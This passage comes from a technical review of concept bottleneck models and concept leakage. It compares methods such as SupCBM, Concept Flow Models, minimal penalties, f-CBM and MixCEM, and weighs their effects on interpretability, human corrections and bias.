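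Limiting the number of concepts does not ensure the predictor picks the right ones either. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant concepts with scores made from the real concepts' scores plus noise. At an NEC of 5, these made up 42% to 78% of the concepts a sparse linear predictor selected, depending on the dataset. Even without added concepts, a linear model trained on satellite images used "streetlights and road signs" as evidence for "Sea & Lake".

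Bénard and colleagues argue that a concept's true effect is often closer to a step than to a straight line, so a linear predictor uses correlated concepts to correct the fit. Their alternative learns a separate curve for each concept and drops concepts whose curves explain little. It chose irrelevant concepts 0% to 24% of the time at the same NEC. They acknowledge that it does not prevent task leakage, since a flexible curve can also use extra task information in a relevant concept's score.

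### Giving each class its own concepts

Sun and colleagues go further and do away with the learned label predictor. In their model, SupCBM, a fixed table of zeros and ones records which concepts belong to which class. The total for class j is

l_j = Σ c_i I_ij

where c_i is the probability of concept i, and I_ij is 1 if the concept belongs to the class. GPT-4 supplies five visible parts for each class and six descriptions of each part, such as "pointed beak". For each training image, the method labels only concepts that belong to the image's own class, and of those keeps the two descriptions of each part that CLIP rates most similar to the image.

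The fixed table blocks the signal in the earlier example of cats and dogs. If both classes include "fur" and "tail", these scores add equally to both totals and cancel in the comparison, so shifting fur up and tail down for cats no longer helps. Only concepts that belong to just one of the two classes can separate them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the table eliminates leakage through soft scores.

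That conclusion is too strong. Although they aim to fix hard CBMs, their class totals add up probabilities, and the task loss helps train the encoder that produces these probabilities. If "whiskers" belongs only to cats, the encoder can raise that concept's score for anything in the picture that suggests a cat. Training on the labels even reinforces this, because "whiskers" is never marked as present on another animal. Nonsense phrases exposed the same weakness in VLG-CBM. Also, if the table assigns all of one class's concepts to a second class as well, the first class can never get a higher total than the second.

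To measure leakage, Sun and colleagues remove the most important concepts from a trained model, a few at a time, and record how fast accuracy falls. They expect accuracy to fall quickly if the model depends on its concepts, and slowly if leaked information is spread over many scores. A linear model with random concepts still reached about 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and about 90% on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower after they removed its top 10% of concepts. SupCBM's accuracy fell fastest, followed by that of a version with a learned label predictor, and then LaBo's.

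The removal test detects leakage that is spread thinly across many scores, as in the projection argument, but it is little use for detecting leakage concentrated in a few. In an extreme case, a model could have one "concept" per class that encodes the class itself. Removing those concepts would immediately destroy the model's accuracy, so the test would rate it as highly resistant to leakage.

### Spreading concepts across a tree

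Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, divide the concepts among the nodes of a decision tree. They build the tree by grouping classes with similar average CLIP embeddings. The first node might separate animals from vehicles, and a later one cats from dogs. Each node uses its own concepts to assign a probability to each branch. The score for a class is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, adjusted by a learned factor. The concept "side doors" can help to separate animals from vehicles, but it affects the choice between cat and dog only if the node for that choice includes it.

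The first proposition concerns random concepts. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the classes in an n-dimensional embedding. An ordinary "flat" model preserves this separation, with high probability, once it has on the order of n random concepts. In a tree with m nodes, each node needs that many of its own, so the total is on the order of mn. If the counts were exactly n and mn, a 512-dimensional embedding would require 512 concepts in a flat model and 2,048 in a four-node tree.

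A second proposition is that the tree can match a flat model's training accuracy while using fewer concepts per decision, if a few meaningful concepts suffice at each node. With R concepts spread evenly over m nodes that each have b branches, one decision uses about (R/m) log_b m concepts. For instance, 400 concepts over 16 two-way nodes would mean 25 per node and about 100 per decision.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the flat model reached 90% accuracy with 64 random phrases. The tree, which divided 64 phrases among four nodes, reached 75%, still far above the 10% expected from guessing. When every node received as many phrases as the whole flat model, the two performed about equally well, in line with the first proposition. But the flat model needed only an eighth as many phrases as there are dimensions, so the proposition does not set a minimum below which random concepts are useless.

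A broader comparison gave both kinds of model the same number of concepts, from 60 on CIFAR-10 to 400 on CUB and TinyImageNet. The flat model with meaningful concepts is LaBo:

| Dataset | Flat, random | Flat, meaningful | Tree, random | Tree, meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 72.3% |
| UCF-101 (actions) | 79.2% | 84.6% | 72.8% | 84.6% |
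| CUB | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 68.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 70.8% |

The tree made random concepts less useful on every dataset without lowering accuracy on meaningful ones. Wang and Paschke measure this as the relative gain from replacing random concepts with meaningful ones. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 19.8% for the tree and 1.9% for LaBo. The benefit was much smaller on TinyImageNet, where the tree still reached over 90% of its normal accuracy with random concepts. The tree's NEC on that dataset was 92, compared with 369 for LaBo, but that is still far more concepts than a person would read through to check a decision.

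A larger gain also does not show that the meaningful scores leak less. The method selects them for how well they predict the classes, and each is still a continuous position along a direction in CLIP's embedding. In one example, the tree gave weight to "orange streaks" on a kingfisher that had none.

### Does less leakage mean less bias?

A bottleneck that passes on only objects and places should hide a person's gender from the label predictor. Tong and colleagues tested this on 20,792 images of 200 activities from ImSitu, a set of photographs of people doing things such as frying or pedalling. Men and women were almost equally common overall, but within an activity the more common gender made up 61.5% of the images on average.

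Their measure, bias amplification, is the difference between how well one can guess a person's gender from the model's predicted activity and how well one can guess it from the true activity after adding enough random errors to match the model's performance. A positive difference means the model's mistakes are more closely related to gender than random errors would be.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
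|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 30.7% | 7.1% |
| Classifier on CLIP's image embedding | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| CBM with sparse weights | 41.5% | 8.2% |

The bottleneck barely reduced the bias, although most of its concepts were things like kettles, beaches and laptops. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign of leakage. Some of the bias could also come from what the concepts are meant to represent, since the list included "perfume" and "makeup brush", whose true labels may well be related to gender in these photographs.

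Stronger evidence came from removing the concepts most closely associated with gender. When the researchers retrained the model without them, it learned to pass on gender through other concepts. Removal worked only when they set those concepts to zero at test time without retraining the model.

The filter that keeps the k strongest concepts gave a better balance of accuracy and bias than sparse weights did, and it needs no gender labels, but some leakage remained. Adding adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to predict gender from the model's output and trains the model to prevent this, cut bias by 28% with very little loss of accuracy. This reduction can't be attributed to less leakage alone, because adversarial debiasing targets gender information whether it comes from leakage or from the concepts' real meaning.

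## Penalising extra information in continuous scores

Almudévar and colleagues point out that ordinary training makes a concept recoverable from its score without limiting what else the score contains. At the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, they presented a penalty, added to the training loss, that trains the encoder to leave out information the concept labels do not account for. The scores stay continuous, unlike those of a hard model.

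### Making a score depend only on its concept

An encoder computes its scores from the input alone, so the information in the score for concept i splits exactly into two parts:

I(Ĉ_i;X) = I(Ĉ_i;C_i) + I(Ĉ_i;X|C_i)

The information a concept score carries about the input has two parts. The first is what the score reveals about its own concept, and the second is what it reveals about the input to someone who already knows the concept label. The concept loss increases the first part but does not limit the second. Almudévar and colleagues call a model minimal when the second part is zero, so that the score depends on the input only through the concept. All photographs of black-winged birds would then produce the same distribution of wing scores, whatever the species.

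To turn this condition into a penalty, let the encoder output a distribution of possible scores for each input, p(ĉ_i|x), instead of a single number. Write p(ĉ_i|c_i) for the distribution of scores over all inputs with the same concept label. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. The extra information is the average divergence between the two:

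I(Ĉ_i;X|C_i) = E[KL(p(ĉ_i|x) ‖ p(ĉ_i|c_i))]

The second distribution is hard to compute, because it mixes the scores of every image with that label and changes at each training step. The method therefore substitutes a simple distribution, q(ĉ_i|c_i), that depends only on the label. The resulting penalty is

E[KL(p(ĉ_i|x) ‖ q(ĉ_i|c_i))] = I(Ĉ_i;X|C_i) + E[KL(p(ĉ_i|c_i) ‖ q(ĉ_i|c_i))]

The last term cannot be negative, so the penalty is an upper bound on the extra information. Training adds the penalty to the task and concept losses, with a weight that sets how strictly the model must follow the condition.

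Suppose, for example, that both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and q is centred on 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". An image's penalty is then half the squared distance between its mean logit and the centre. In the earlier example with the score σ(2x), the inputs 0.5 and 2 have logits of 1 and 4, so their penalties are 2 and 0.5 nats. The concept loss alone would push both logits upwards and could leave a gap between them. The penalty pulls both towards 3, and if they meet there, the score no longer shows which input was above 1. De Santis and colleagues' penalty on concept vectors works the same way.

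If the noise in each score is independent, the sum of the penalties over all concepts is an upper bound on the information the scores jointly reveal beyond the labels. A sum of zero would mean that even combinations of scores carry no extra information. But a penalty of only 0.01 nats per concept allows up to 1.6 bits over the 112 CUB concepts, about a fifth of the information needed to identify the species.

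The bound also depends on the noise. If the label predictor receives the mean of each distribution instead of a noisy draw, it can use any remaining difference between the means, however small, given large enough weights.

The condition cannot hold for some images. If a blurred photograph could show either black or brown wings, its scores would have to follow the distributions for "present" and "absent" at once. That is possible only if the two distributions are the same, in which case the score is useless. The encoder will instead give such images intermediate scores, which still reveal that the images are ambiguous.

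### What the penalty does to an intervention

A person who corrects a logit needs a replacement value. Koh and colleagues used a high or low percentile of the training values, which can bring in leaked information. Suppose an ordinary encoder gives crows a black-wing logit of about 4 and blackbirds about 2. If it misses one blackbird's black wings and someone raises the logit to 4, the label predictor also receives evidence that the bird is a crow.

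When a concept is corrected in a minimal model, q(ĉ_i|c_i) supplies the new score. In the illustration above, a correction to "present" sets the logit to about 3, which is where other black-winged birds score. The correction therefore conveys wing colour and little else, and replacing a score that was already right changes almost nothing.

### Comparison with ordinary and hard models

On MPI3D, where the concept set is incomplete, Almudévar and colleagues found that the minimal model classified 24.9% of the shapes correctly, close to the hard models' 24.2% and far below the ordinary CBM's 99.9%. The hard models passed on only the labels, so the minimal model's continuous scores gave the label predictor almost nothing useful beyond the labels.

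The penalty acts on the scores themselves, so the scores that a user reads should also contain less extra information. A threshold leaves that information in the scores to which it is applied.

The method worked much less well on CIFAR-10, where leakage barely fell. This may be partly because many concepts are hard to make out in such small photographs. The penalty also applies only to training images, so an encoder that gives those images nearly uniform scores may still give new images more varied scores.

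### Declining to use unfamiliar inputs

The problem is greatest for inputs unlike any in the training data. An encoder trained only on fours and fives can satisfy the condition perfectly and still give informative scores to a seven. GlanceNets, which Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2022, were an early attempt to handle this case.

A GlanceNet is a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes an image as a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them. Some of the numbers correspond to concepts, and only these reach the label predictor. The model uses the others only to reconstruct the image, so they can hold unlabelled information without affecting the prediction.

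Training here also includes a KL penalty, but the penalty pulls each image's code towards the centre of its task class rather than towards a value set by each concept. This made no difference in the digit test, because the classes were the digits four and five themselves. If the task were to name bird species, the same penalty would favour scores that differ between species with identical concept labels, which is task leakage.

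The designers mainly aimed for alignment, meaning that each concept score depends on one underlying property of the image and either consistently rises or consistently falls as that property increases. They compared GlanceNets with ordinary CBMs on three image datasets, with concept labels for 1% to 100% of the training examples. GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as accurate in 14.

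Better alignment did not reduce leakage, though. On the test with simple shapes, a GlanceNet without its rejection step scored 98% on the paper's leakage scale, compared with 80% for the ordinary CBM. With the step, it rejected almost all the test images and leakage was negligible. The step will probably also reject about one in twenty images like those in the training set, because the designers set its thresholds to accept 95% of the training examples.

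*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) states that GlanceNets avoid leakage, but that the concepts must match the vocabulary of the person using the model. Learning that vocabulary takes a moderate number of annotations from the person, and how best to collect them remains an open problem.

### Limiting all information about the input

A different penalty in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* draws on the information bottleneck, a principle from 2000 for finding representations that keep what predicts a target and discard the rest. With Z for the image features from which the model computes its concept scores, the aim is to maximise

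I(Z;Ĉ) + I(Ĉ;Y) − β I(X;Ĉ)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the minimal model's penalty, I(X;Ĉ) includes all the information the scores carry about the input, even information about the concepts. The concept loss has to counteract the penalty to keep the information about the concepts.

The second term is a more serious problem because it rewards scores for predicting the task, whether or not the concept labels account for the information in the scores. An information bottleneck discards what is irrelevant to the task, such as the background of a photograph. Task leakage is relevant to the task by definition, so the objective rewards the encoder for keeping it.

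The researchers implemented the objective in two ways. One estimates I(X;Ĉ) directly and adds β times the estimate to the usual losses. It adds random noise to each score, then compares how probable the scores are for their own image with how probable they are across other randomly chosen training images. The estimate is high when the scores would be unlikely for any other image.

The other version replaces the information terms with bounds, and I(X;Ĉ) disappears as a separate term. What remains is

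task loss + (1 − β) × (concept loss − entropy of the scores)

The entropy term rewards noise, which limits information. Raising β is meant to strengthen the penalty, but in theory could weaken it, because a higher β shrinks both this reward and the concept loss, and weaker concept supervision usually increases leakage.

Tests covered CUB, AwA2 and aPY, a dataset of varied objects in 32 classes. The table shows results on CUB for the version that estimates I(X;Ĉ). IntCEM is a concept embedding model trained to expect interventions:

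| Model | Species right: without → with penalty | OIS: without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8% → 72.6% | 0.047 → 0.020 |
| Hard, joint | 65.0% → 65.5% | 0.043 → 0.026 |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% → 69.1% | 0.038 → 0.037 |
| Autoregressive | 76.1% → 77.4% | 0.039 → 0.027 |
| ProbCBM | 71.8% → 73.4% | 0.043 → 0.026 |
| IntCEM | 75.9% → 77.3% | 0.087 → 0.061 |

The penalty did not reduce accuracy on CUB. On AwA2, most changes were within about a percentage point in either direction, and on aPY the soft joint model improved from 79.7% to 86.0%. Training length mattered more on CUB. After 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100, the soft joint model reached 79.5% without the penalty and 81.0% with it.

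The evidence that leakage fell is weaker than it appears in the table. The oracle impurity score (OIS) does not measure task leakage, the kind this objective is least likely to remove. An OIS of 0.047 is also small enough to come from chance errors in computing it. The hard independent model gained the most accuracy while its OIS hardly changed, so the accuracy gains need not come from cleaner concepts. On AwA2, the leakage results for the unpenalised autoregressive model and ProbCBM are identical to the CUB results, presumably because of a copying error.

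Two further checks raise doubts about how the method works. In the soft joint model, both versions of the penalty increased the measured I(X;Ĉ), which they were supposed to limit, although the penalty did lower it in IntCEM. The researchers suggest that the ordinary soft joint model had compressed its input too much and lost useful features. If so, compression cannot explain the lower OIS in that model. Accuracy on CUB also showed no clear trend across six values of β from 0.1 to 0.9, staying between 72.2% and 72.9%. The researchers did not report a test with the added noise but no penalty, which would show whether the noise alone produced the gains.

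### Penalising task leakage directly

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* instead builds a leakage score into the loss. Its model, f-CBM, uses CLIP to encode an image and a text together, then scores the concepts from both. For each concept, the leakage loss is

[(Î(Ĉ_i;Y) − Î(C_i;Y)) / H(Y)]²

The bracketed difference is the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) before negative values are set to zero, and Î denotes an estimate of mutual information. Squaring the difference also penalises concept scores that carry less information about the task than their labels do, so the loss discourages the encoder from discarding information.

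Training requires an estimate that changes smoothly as the scores change, which rules out counting scores in bins. The researchers use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve at each example's score and averages the curves to approximate the distribution. They do this once for all examples and once for each class. If a concept's scores are distributed differently in different classes, the estimated information is high. The weight of the leakage loss rises gradually from zero so that the loss does not interfere with early concept learning.

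In one example, the researchers used four sections of N24News, a dataset of news articles with photographs. Early in training, the scores for "athletic performance" were highest for sports articles, as they should be, but also differed clearly between food, music and technology. Later, the scores for those three sections were nearly the same.

The model's second new component is a more flexible label predictor, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN). It learns a separate curve for each combination of concept and class and adds up the results, so the encoder has less need to compensate for a predictor that is too simple. Tests on N24News varied the two components:

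| Change | Task leakage (CTL) | Concept error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor → KAN | 0.208 → 0.145 | 0.220 → 0.107 | 98.11% → 98.04% |
| No leakage loss → leakage loss | 0.279 → 0.075 | 0.170 → 0.158 | 98.18% → 97.97% |

The leakage loss therefore accounts for most of the fall in leakage, and the KAN for most of the improvement in the concepts. Interconcept leakage also fell, although the loss does not target it.

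The numbers also suggest that the two components depend on each other. Both pairs of leakage results have a mean of about 0.177, as they would if each were an average over both settings of the other component. With both components, f-CBM had a CTL of 0.005 in the main comparison. If that result comes from the same experiment, subtraction gives the other three:

| | No leakage loss | Leakage loss |
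|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor | 0.271 | 0.145 |
| KAN | 0.285 | 0.005 |

By this reconstruction, the KAN made the leakage loss far more effective but did not reduce leakage by itself. This may be because a flexible predictor can do without leaked information but will still use it if no loss term penalises the encoder for supplying it.

The main comparison included N24News, two text datasets and 15 of the CUB species, with text descriptions generated from each bird's attributes. The table gives results for the smaller of two CLIP networks:

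| Dataset | Accuracy without concepts | Independent CBM: accuracy, CTL | f-CBM: accuracy, CTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (text) | 90.6% | 86.6%, 0.028 | 90.6%, 0.005 |
| N24News | 98.5% | 97.3%, 0.027 | 97.7%, 0.005 |
| CUB, 15 species | 91.3% | 66.2%, 0.032 | 79.3%, 0.026 |

On the other text dataset, DBpedia, f-CBM reached 99.2% accuracy with a CTL of 0.003. Accuracy fell by less than one point on the news datasets but by 12 points on the bird dataset, CUB. With the larger CLIP network, f-CBM leaked more than the independent model on CUB, with a CTL of 0.045 against 0.025. A competing model that trained with a side channel and removed it afterwards had a CTL of 0.377 on N24News, which suggests that a temporary side channel does not keep unlabelled information out of the scores.

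A low CTL is also weaker evidence of low leakage when the model was trained to minimise almost the same quantity, because the loss and the CTL miss the same kinds of leakage, such as information carried only by a combination of scores.

Extra information can also come from the concept labels. For N24News, a language model proposed 195 concepts, and the "true" value of each was the sum of its similarity to the image, measured with CLIP, and its similarity to the text, measured with a language encoder. If the values for "athletic performance" already differ between food and technology articles, the loss will preserve that difference.

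### When the concepts leave something out

When the concept set is incomplete, a successful penalty should produce a drop like the one on MPI3D, from 99.9% to 24.9%. The minimal model's penalty cannot distinguish a harmful signal from information that the task needs but no concept describes. Espinosa Zarlenga uses this drawback as part of the argument for keeping some leakage.

A weaker penalty reduces accuracy less but leaves more extra information in the scores. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that, with the most informative half of the CUB concepts removed, the soft joint model had an OIS of 0.163 without the paper's penalty and 0.132 with it. Both values are far above the 0.047 of the unpenalised model with all its concepts, so completing the concept set lowered the OIS more than adding the penalty did.

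Verghese and colleagues penalise the harm that leakage can cause, rather than the leaked information. The training loss for their side-channel models penalises any rise in task loss as a person corrects concepts one by one.

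## Effects on explanations and human corrections, and the case for keeping some leakage

Removing leakage can greatly reduce accuracy when concepts are missing, so it matters how much harm leakage does if it stays. Almudévar and colleagues state the usual view that leakage makes a model harder to interpret and correct. Both effects appear in Parisini and colleagues' biopsy example, where the right treatment also depends on metastasis, the spread of the cancer to other parts of the body.

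### A weight that measures two things

Suppose the biopsy images contain faint signs of metastasis, while every named concept describes the local tissue. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that drug treatment of the whole body is right only for high-grade tumours that have spread, and that 30% of high-grade tumours have spread. A leaky encoder could give the concept "high grade" the scores s below. The label predictor computes 20s − 17 and converts the result into a probability of recommending the drugs. The numbers are invented:

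| Patient's tumour | Score for "high grade" | Probability of recommending drugs | Probability after a pathologist confirms the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| High grade, has spread | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| High grade, has not spread | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Low grade | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first two patients have the same tumour grade but get opposite recommendations. The difference comes entirely from the signs of metastasis, which no concept names. A predictor that received the true grade would give both patients a probability of 0.30. The weight of 20 therefore mixes the influence of grade with that of metastasis. A doctor who reads this weight would conclude that the model relies heavily on grade, and cannot separate the two influences without knowing what else the score contains.

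The last column shows the effect of a correction. The pathologist confirms that the grade is high, which sets the score to 1 for both patients. The model had already classified the grade correctly, but its recommendation for the second patient changes from right to wrong because the old score also indicated that the cancer had not spread, and the new value removes that information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* similarly explains that such losses occur because a person's edit gives the concept only the intended information, while the label predictor had come to depend on more.

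A correction erases leaked information only if the number the person replaces contains it. In concept embedding models (CEMs) and models with a side channel, the information remains after a correction. The second patient's recommendation could then stay correct, but keeping the information has a drawback when the input is unlike the training data.

### Leakage poisoning

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested corrections on images unlike those used in training. One of their motivating examples is a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. Corrections ought to be especially useful in such cases, because the model may misjudge the concepts but the radiologist can supply them.

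They imitated this by adding "salt and pepper" noise, random very bright or very dark specks, to at most 10% of each test image, then correcting concepts in random order. In an ordinary CBM, accuracy on noisy images rose to match accuracy on clean ones. Each correction writes a fixed value, such as 1 for "present", so once every concept is correct, the label predictor receives the same numbers whether or not the image was noisy. A CEM's accuracy on noisy images remained well below its accuracy on clean ones, even with every concept corrected. A correction in a CEM selects one of two vectors, but the encoder computes both from the noisy image, so the extra information in them no longer resembles anything the label predictor was trained on.

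The researchers call this leakage poisoning. They also plotted the CEM's vectors in two dimensions, and the vectors for noisy images stayed apart from those for clean images after all the corrections were made. Such plots can distort distances, so the gap in accuracy is the better evidence.

They describe the problem as a conflict between two desirable properties of a concept model. Completeness-agnosticism means that accuracy does not depend on which concepts happened to be labelled. Bounded intervenability means that after a person supplies some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible predictor that knows only those concepts. In the example with four equally common species, someone who knows only that the wings are black can name the species half the time, so a model told about the black wings should be right at least half the time, however bad the photograph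 is. When the concept set is incomplete, completeness-agnosticism requires information that survives a correction, while bounded intervenability requires that this information not push accuracy below that minimum once it becomes unreliable.

Their own model, MixCEM, tries to satisfy both by reducing the extra information when the model is unsure of a concept. Like a CEM, it has a vector for "present" and a vector for "absent". Each is now the sum of a fixed part, v, which is the same for every image, and a part that depends on the image, r(x):

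v + (1 − H(p)) r(x)

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its entropy in bits. At p = 0.99 the model keeps 92% of the image-dependent part, at 0.9 it keeps 53%, and at 0.5 it keeps none. The researchers chose this rule because the CEM's concept predictions were much less certain on noisy images. Training also includes a task loss computed from the fixed parts alone, combined according to the true concept labels, so the label predictor learns to work without the image-dependent parts.

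On clean images, MixCEM was about as accurate as a CEM. The incomplete versions of the datasets in this table keep a random 25% of the CUB concepts and 10% of the AwA2 concepts:

| Model | CUB | CUB, incomplete | AwA2, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary CBM | 71.0% | 56.5% | 76.3% |
| CEM | 76.7% | 74.4% | 90.1% |
| MixCEM | 76.5% | 74.5% | 88.7% |

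Corrections on noisy images helped MixCEM far more than they helped the CEM. On the incomplete version of AwA2, MixCEM's accuracy with corrections was up to about 48% better than the CEM's. Its accuracy stayed near or above the minimum set by bounded intervenability on most of the datasets, but not on CIFAR-10, where CLIP supplied the concept labels, and only partly on CelebA, where the labels are subjective. Without corrections, MixCEM's advantage was modest. With noise in 5% of the pixels, it identified 29.7% of the birds from the incomplete concept set, compared with 24.1% for the CEM. Both models identified about 74% on clean photographs.

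A related test used TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the background of each training photograph is a clue to the species. When the test photographs lacked this clue and the concept set was incomplete, MixCEM with every concept corrected beat IntCEM, the CEM trained for interventions, by more than ten percentage points. With a complete concept set and no corrections, ProbCBM did better than both. The researchers suggest this is because ProbCBM also uses vectors that are the same for every image.

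MixCEM has two limitations that its designers acknowledge. If an image is too poor for even the expert to judge a concept, nobody can correct that concept, and harmful information may still get through. When concepts are missing, corrections also do not always restore accuracy on altered images to its level on clean ones. The entropy rule can also fail because neural networks are sometimes confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs, and a confident prediction keeps the image-dependent part almost intact.

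A model whose corrections are immune to poisoning can be less accurate on clean images. On the incomplete version of CUB, the ordinary CBM, which has this immunity, was 18 points less accurate than the CEM.

### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argued at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that researchers should learn to control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The paper assumes that concept sets are usually incomplete, and it argues that this also applies to concepts that language models or CLIP supply automatically. Models built on such concepts are still less accurate than ordinary networks, which the paper takes as a sign that the concepts leave something out. That inference is plausible but not certain, since poorly measured concepts would also lower accuracy.

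The next premise is that people will not accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for a more interpretable model, and the paper cites user studies to support it. This preference probably holds better for sorting photographs than for decisions that someone must later justify.

The rest of the argument is mostly about definitions. If the concepts are incomplete, scores that contain only their own concepts cannot supply the missing task information, I(Y;X|C). An accurate model must therefore get this information to the label predictor in some other way, and under Espinosa Zarlenga's definition every such way counts as leakage, including a side channel. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead treats side channels as a legitimate exception. People who want "benign leakage" may therefore want the same model as people who want clean concept scores plus a side channel.

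The last premise sets out when leakage is benign. Divide the representation of each concept, Ĉ_i, into the part that a person changes in an intervention, C̄_i, and a remainder, R_i. Let R stand for all the remainders together, and let the subscript −i mean "every concept except i". There are two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The remainders hold all the task information that the concept labels lack.
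- **Localisation:** I(Y;C̄_i|R_i,Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y;C_i|C_−i). The part that a person edits adds as much information about the task as the true concept label would.

The four-species example shows why both sufficiency and localisation are needed. Suppose the only concept is "has black wings", and a side channel serves as the remainder. If the side channel records belly colour, it supplies the missing bit, so sufficiency holds. The wing score adds 1 bit to what the side channel provides, which is as much as the wing label alone gives about the species, so localisation holds too. If the side channel records the species, sufficiency still holds, but localisation fails because the wing score adds nothing. The label predictor can then ignore the wing score, and correcting it may have no effect.

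Both conditions describe the representation, not the label predictor, which can ignore a concept even when the information about it is in the right place. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore presents the conditions as necessary but not sufficient for a model that is accurate and open to correction.

### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to the usual task and concept losses. During training, the method replaces every predicted concept with its true label, leaves the remainders as they are, and computes the task loss again:

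L_int = average of L_y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

The notation g(x | C := c) means the encoder's output after all the corrections. The weight λ_int sets how much this full-correction loss counts. Computing the loss requires only one more run of the label predictor per batch, and adding it lengthened CEM training by about 10%.

The paper proves a link between this loss and sufficiency. If corrections leave exactly the true labels and the remainders, and the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is

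H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

Training cannot change H(Y|C), the uncertainty that remains about the task when every concept label is known. It can lower the loss further only by increasing I(Y;R|C), which must be high for sufficiency. In the example with one wing concept, H(Y|C) is 1 bit, and a side channel that records belly colour brings the loss to zero.

The proof assumes that the encoder has somewhere to store the remainders, but an ordinary CBM has only one number per concept, and a full correction overwrites all of these numbers. The full-correction loss then trains the label predictor only on true concept labels, as independent training does. On a version of AwA2 with nine concepts, jointly trained CBMs with soft scores and this extra loss were more accurate than independent ones before correction. They became less accurate as corrections erased the leaked information.

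Localisation is harder to secure because the paper has no direct way to train for it. The paper relies on the hypothesis that neural networks tend to find simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where corrections appear is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga took a network with no concept loss, picked 22 units in its next-to-last layer, and wrote the true concept values into them when computing the full-correction loss. Setting these units to their true values at test time then improved the network's accuracy. The units had also learned to predict their concepts without correction, with an average AUC of about 0.81.

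On CUB with 22 concepts, some leaky models, including CEMs, ProbCBMs and models with a small side channel, improved with corrections at least as much as independent CBMs did. Others barely improved, including joint CBMs with logits, models with a large side channel, and CEMs trained without random interventions, but all of these responded to corrections after training with the full-correction loss. With all 112 concepts, even these models improved without that loss, though less than an independent CBM, so the combination of leakage and missing concepts seems to matter more than leakage alone.

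### What the shared weights show

The most detailed test compares two models on those 22 concepts. One is an independent CBM, representing a model with very little leakage. The other, the leaky model, has a side channel of 500 unnamed activations and was trained with the full-correction loss at a weight of 5. The leaky model identified 73.31% of the birds and the independent model 47.61%, although their concept predictions were almost equally good, with average AUCs of 0.9365 and 0.9390. After several corrections, the leaky model was more accurate than the independent model with every concept corrected.

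Espinosa Zarlenga then asked whether the leaky model uses concepts in the same way as the independent model. Both label predictors are linear, so each species has a list of weights. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights for a species fell on the same concepts in the two models. Two independent CBMs from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the full-correction loss, the model with the side channel shared only 2.01 with the independent one. The paper concludes that if the independent model counts as interpretable, it is hard to see why the leaky one should not.

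The overlap is evidence that the loss works on the named concepts. The side-channel model has 522 activations, and two random sets of five would rarely overlap. The concepts that matter most for a species in the independent model therefore also have the largest weights in the leaky model.

The five concepts with the largest weights may not decide the answer, because the total adds up 522 terms. In a hypothetical example, five named concepts with a weight of 2 each contribute at most 10 to a species' total. If each of the 500 unnamed activations has a weight of 0.1 and a value near 1, together they contribute about 50, yet none of them appears among the top five. The weights also can't be compared directly, because the named scores lie between 0 and 1 while the unnamed activations have no limit. An unnamed activation with a typical value of 20 and a weight of 0.1 has as much effect as a named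 concept that is present and has a weight of 2.

The leaky model's accuracy is 25.7 percentage points higher, so for at least 25.7% of photographs, it is right and the independent model is wrong. Its concept predictions are no better, so its extra accuracy must come largely from the 500 unnamed activations. For roughly one photograph in four, then, a list of the top five concepts leaves out the information that made the answer right.

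Espinosa Zarlenga has two replies to this kind of objection. One is that an incomplete concept set limits every model, so a CBM without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. This reply confuses explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's prediction. The independent model's scores fully determine its answer, even though they do not fully determine the species, so a user with the scores and the weights can recompute that answer. A user of the leaky model also needs the side channel to do this.

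The other reply, that a partial explanation is still useful, is stronger. A model that is right 73% of the time and whose reasoning is partly explained may be preferable to one that is fully explained but wrong more than half the time. The paper also objects, with some justification, that critics call leaky models uninterpretable without saying how to test the claim. But we can test whether a model's answer can be recomputed from its named scores, and the leaky model fails that test.

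Changing the concept values tests their influence more directly than comparing weights does. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) supplies both correct and wrong values. If a model mostly bypasses its concepts, correct values should help little and wrong ones should do little damage. On CUB, a CEM gained less from correct values than an ordinary CBM did. The paper's own model, LDCBM, gained nearly as much as the ordinary CBM, and it lost more accuracy than the CEM when every value was wrong. The paper uses these results to measure how responsive a model is to its concepts, not to measure leakage directly. The same test on the model with 500 unnamed activations would show how much its answers depend on the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga reports only the results with correct values, which raised accuracy.

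### How a true correction can do harm

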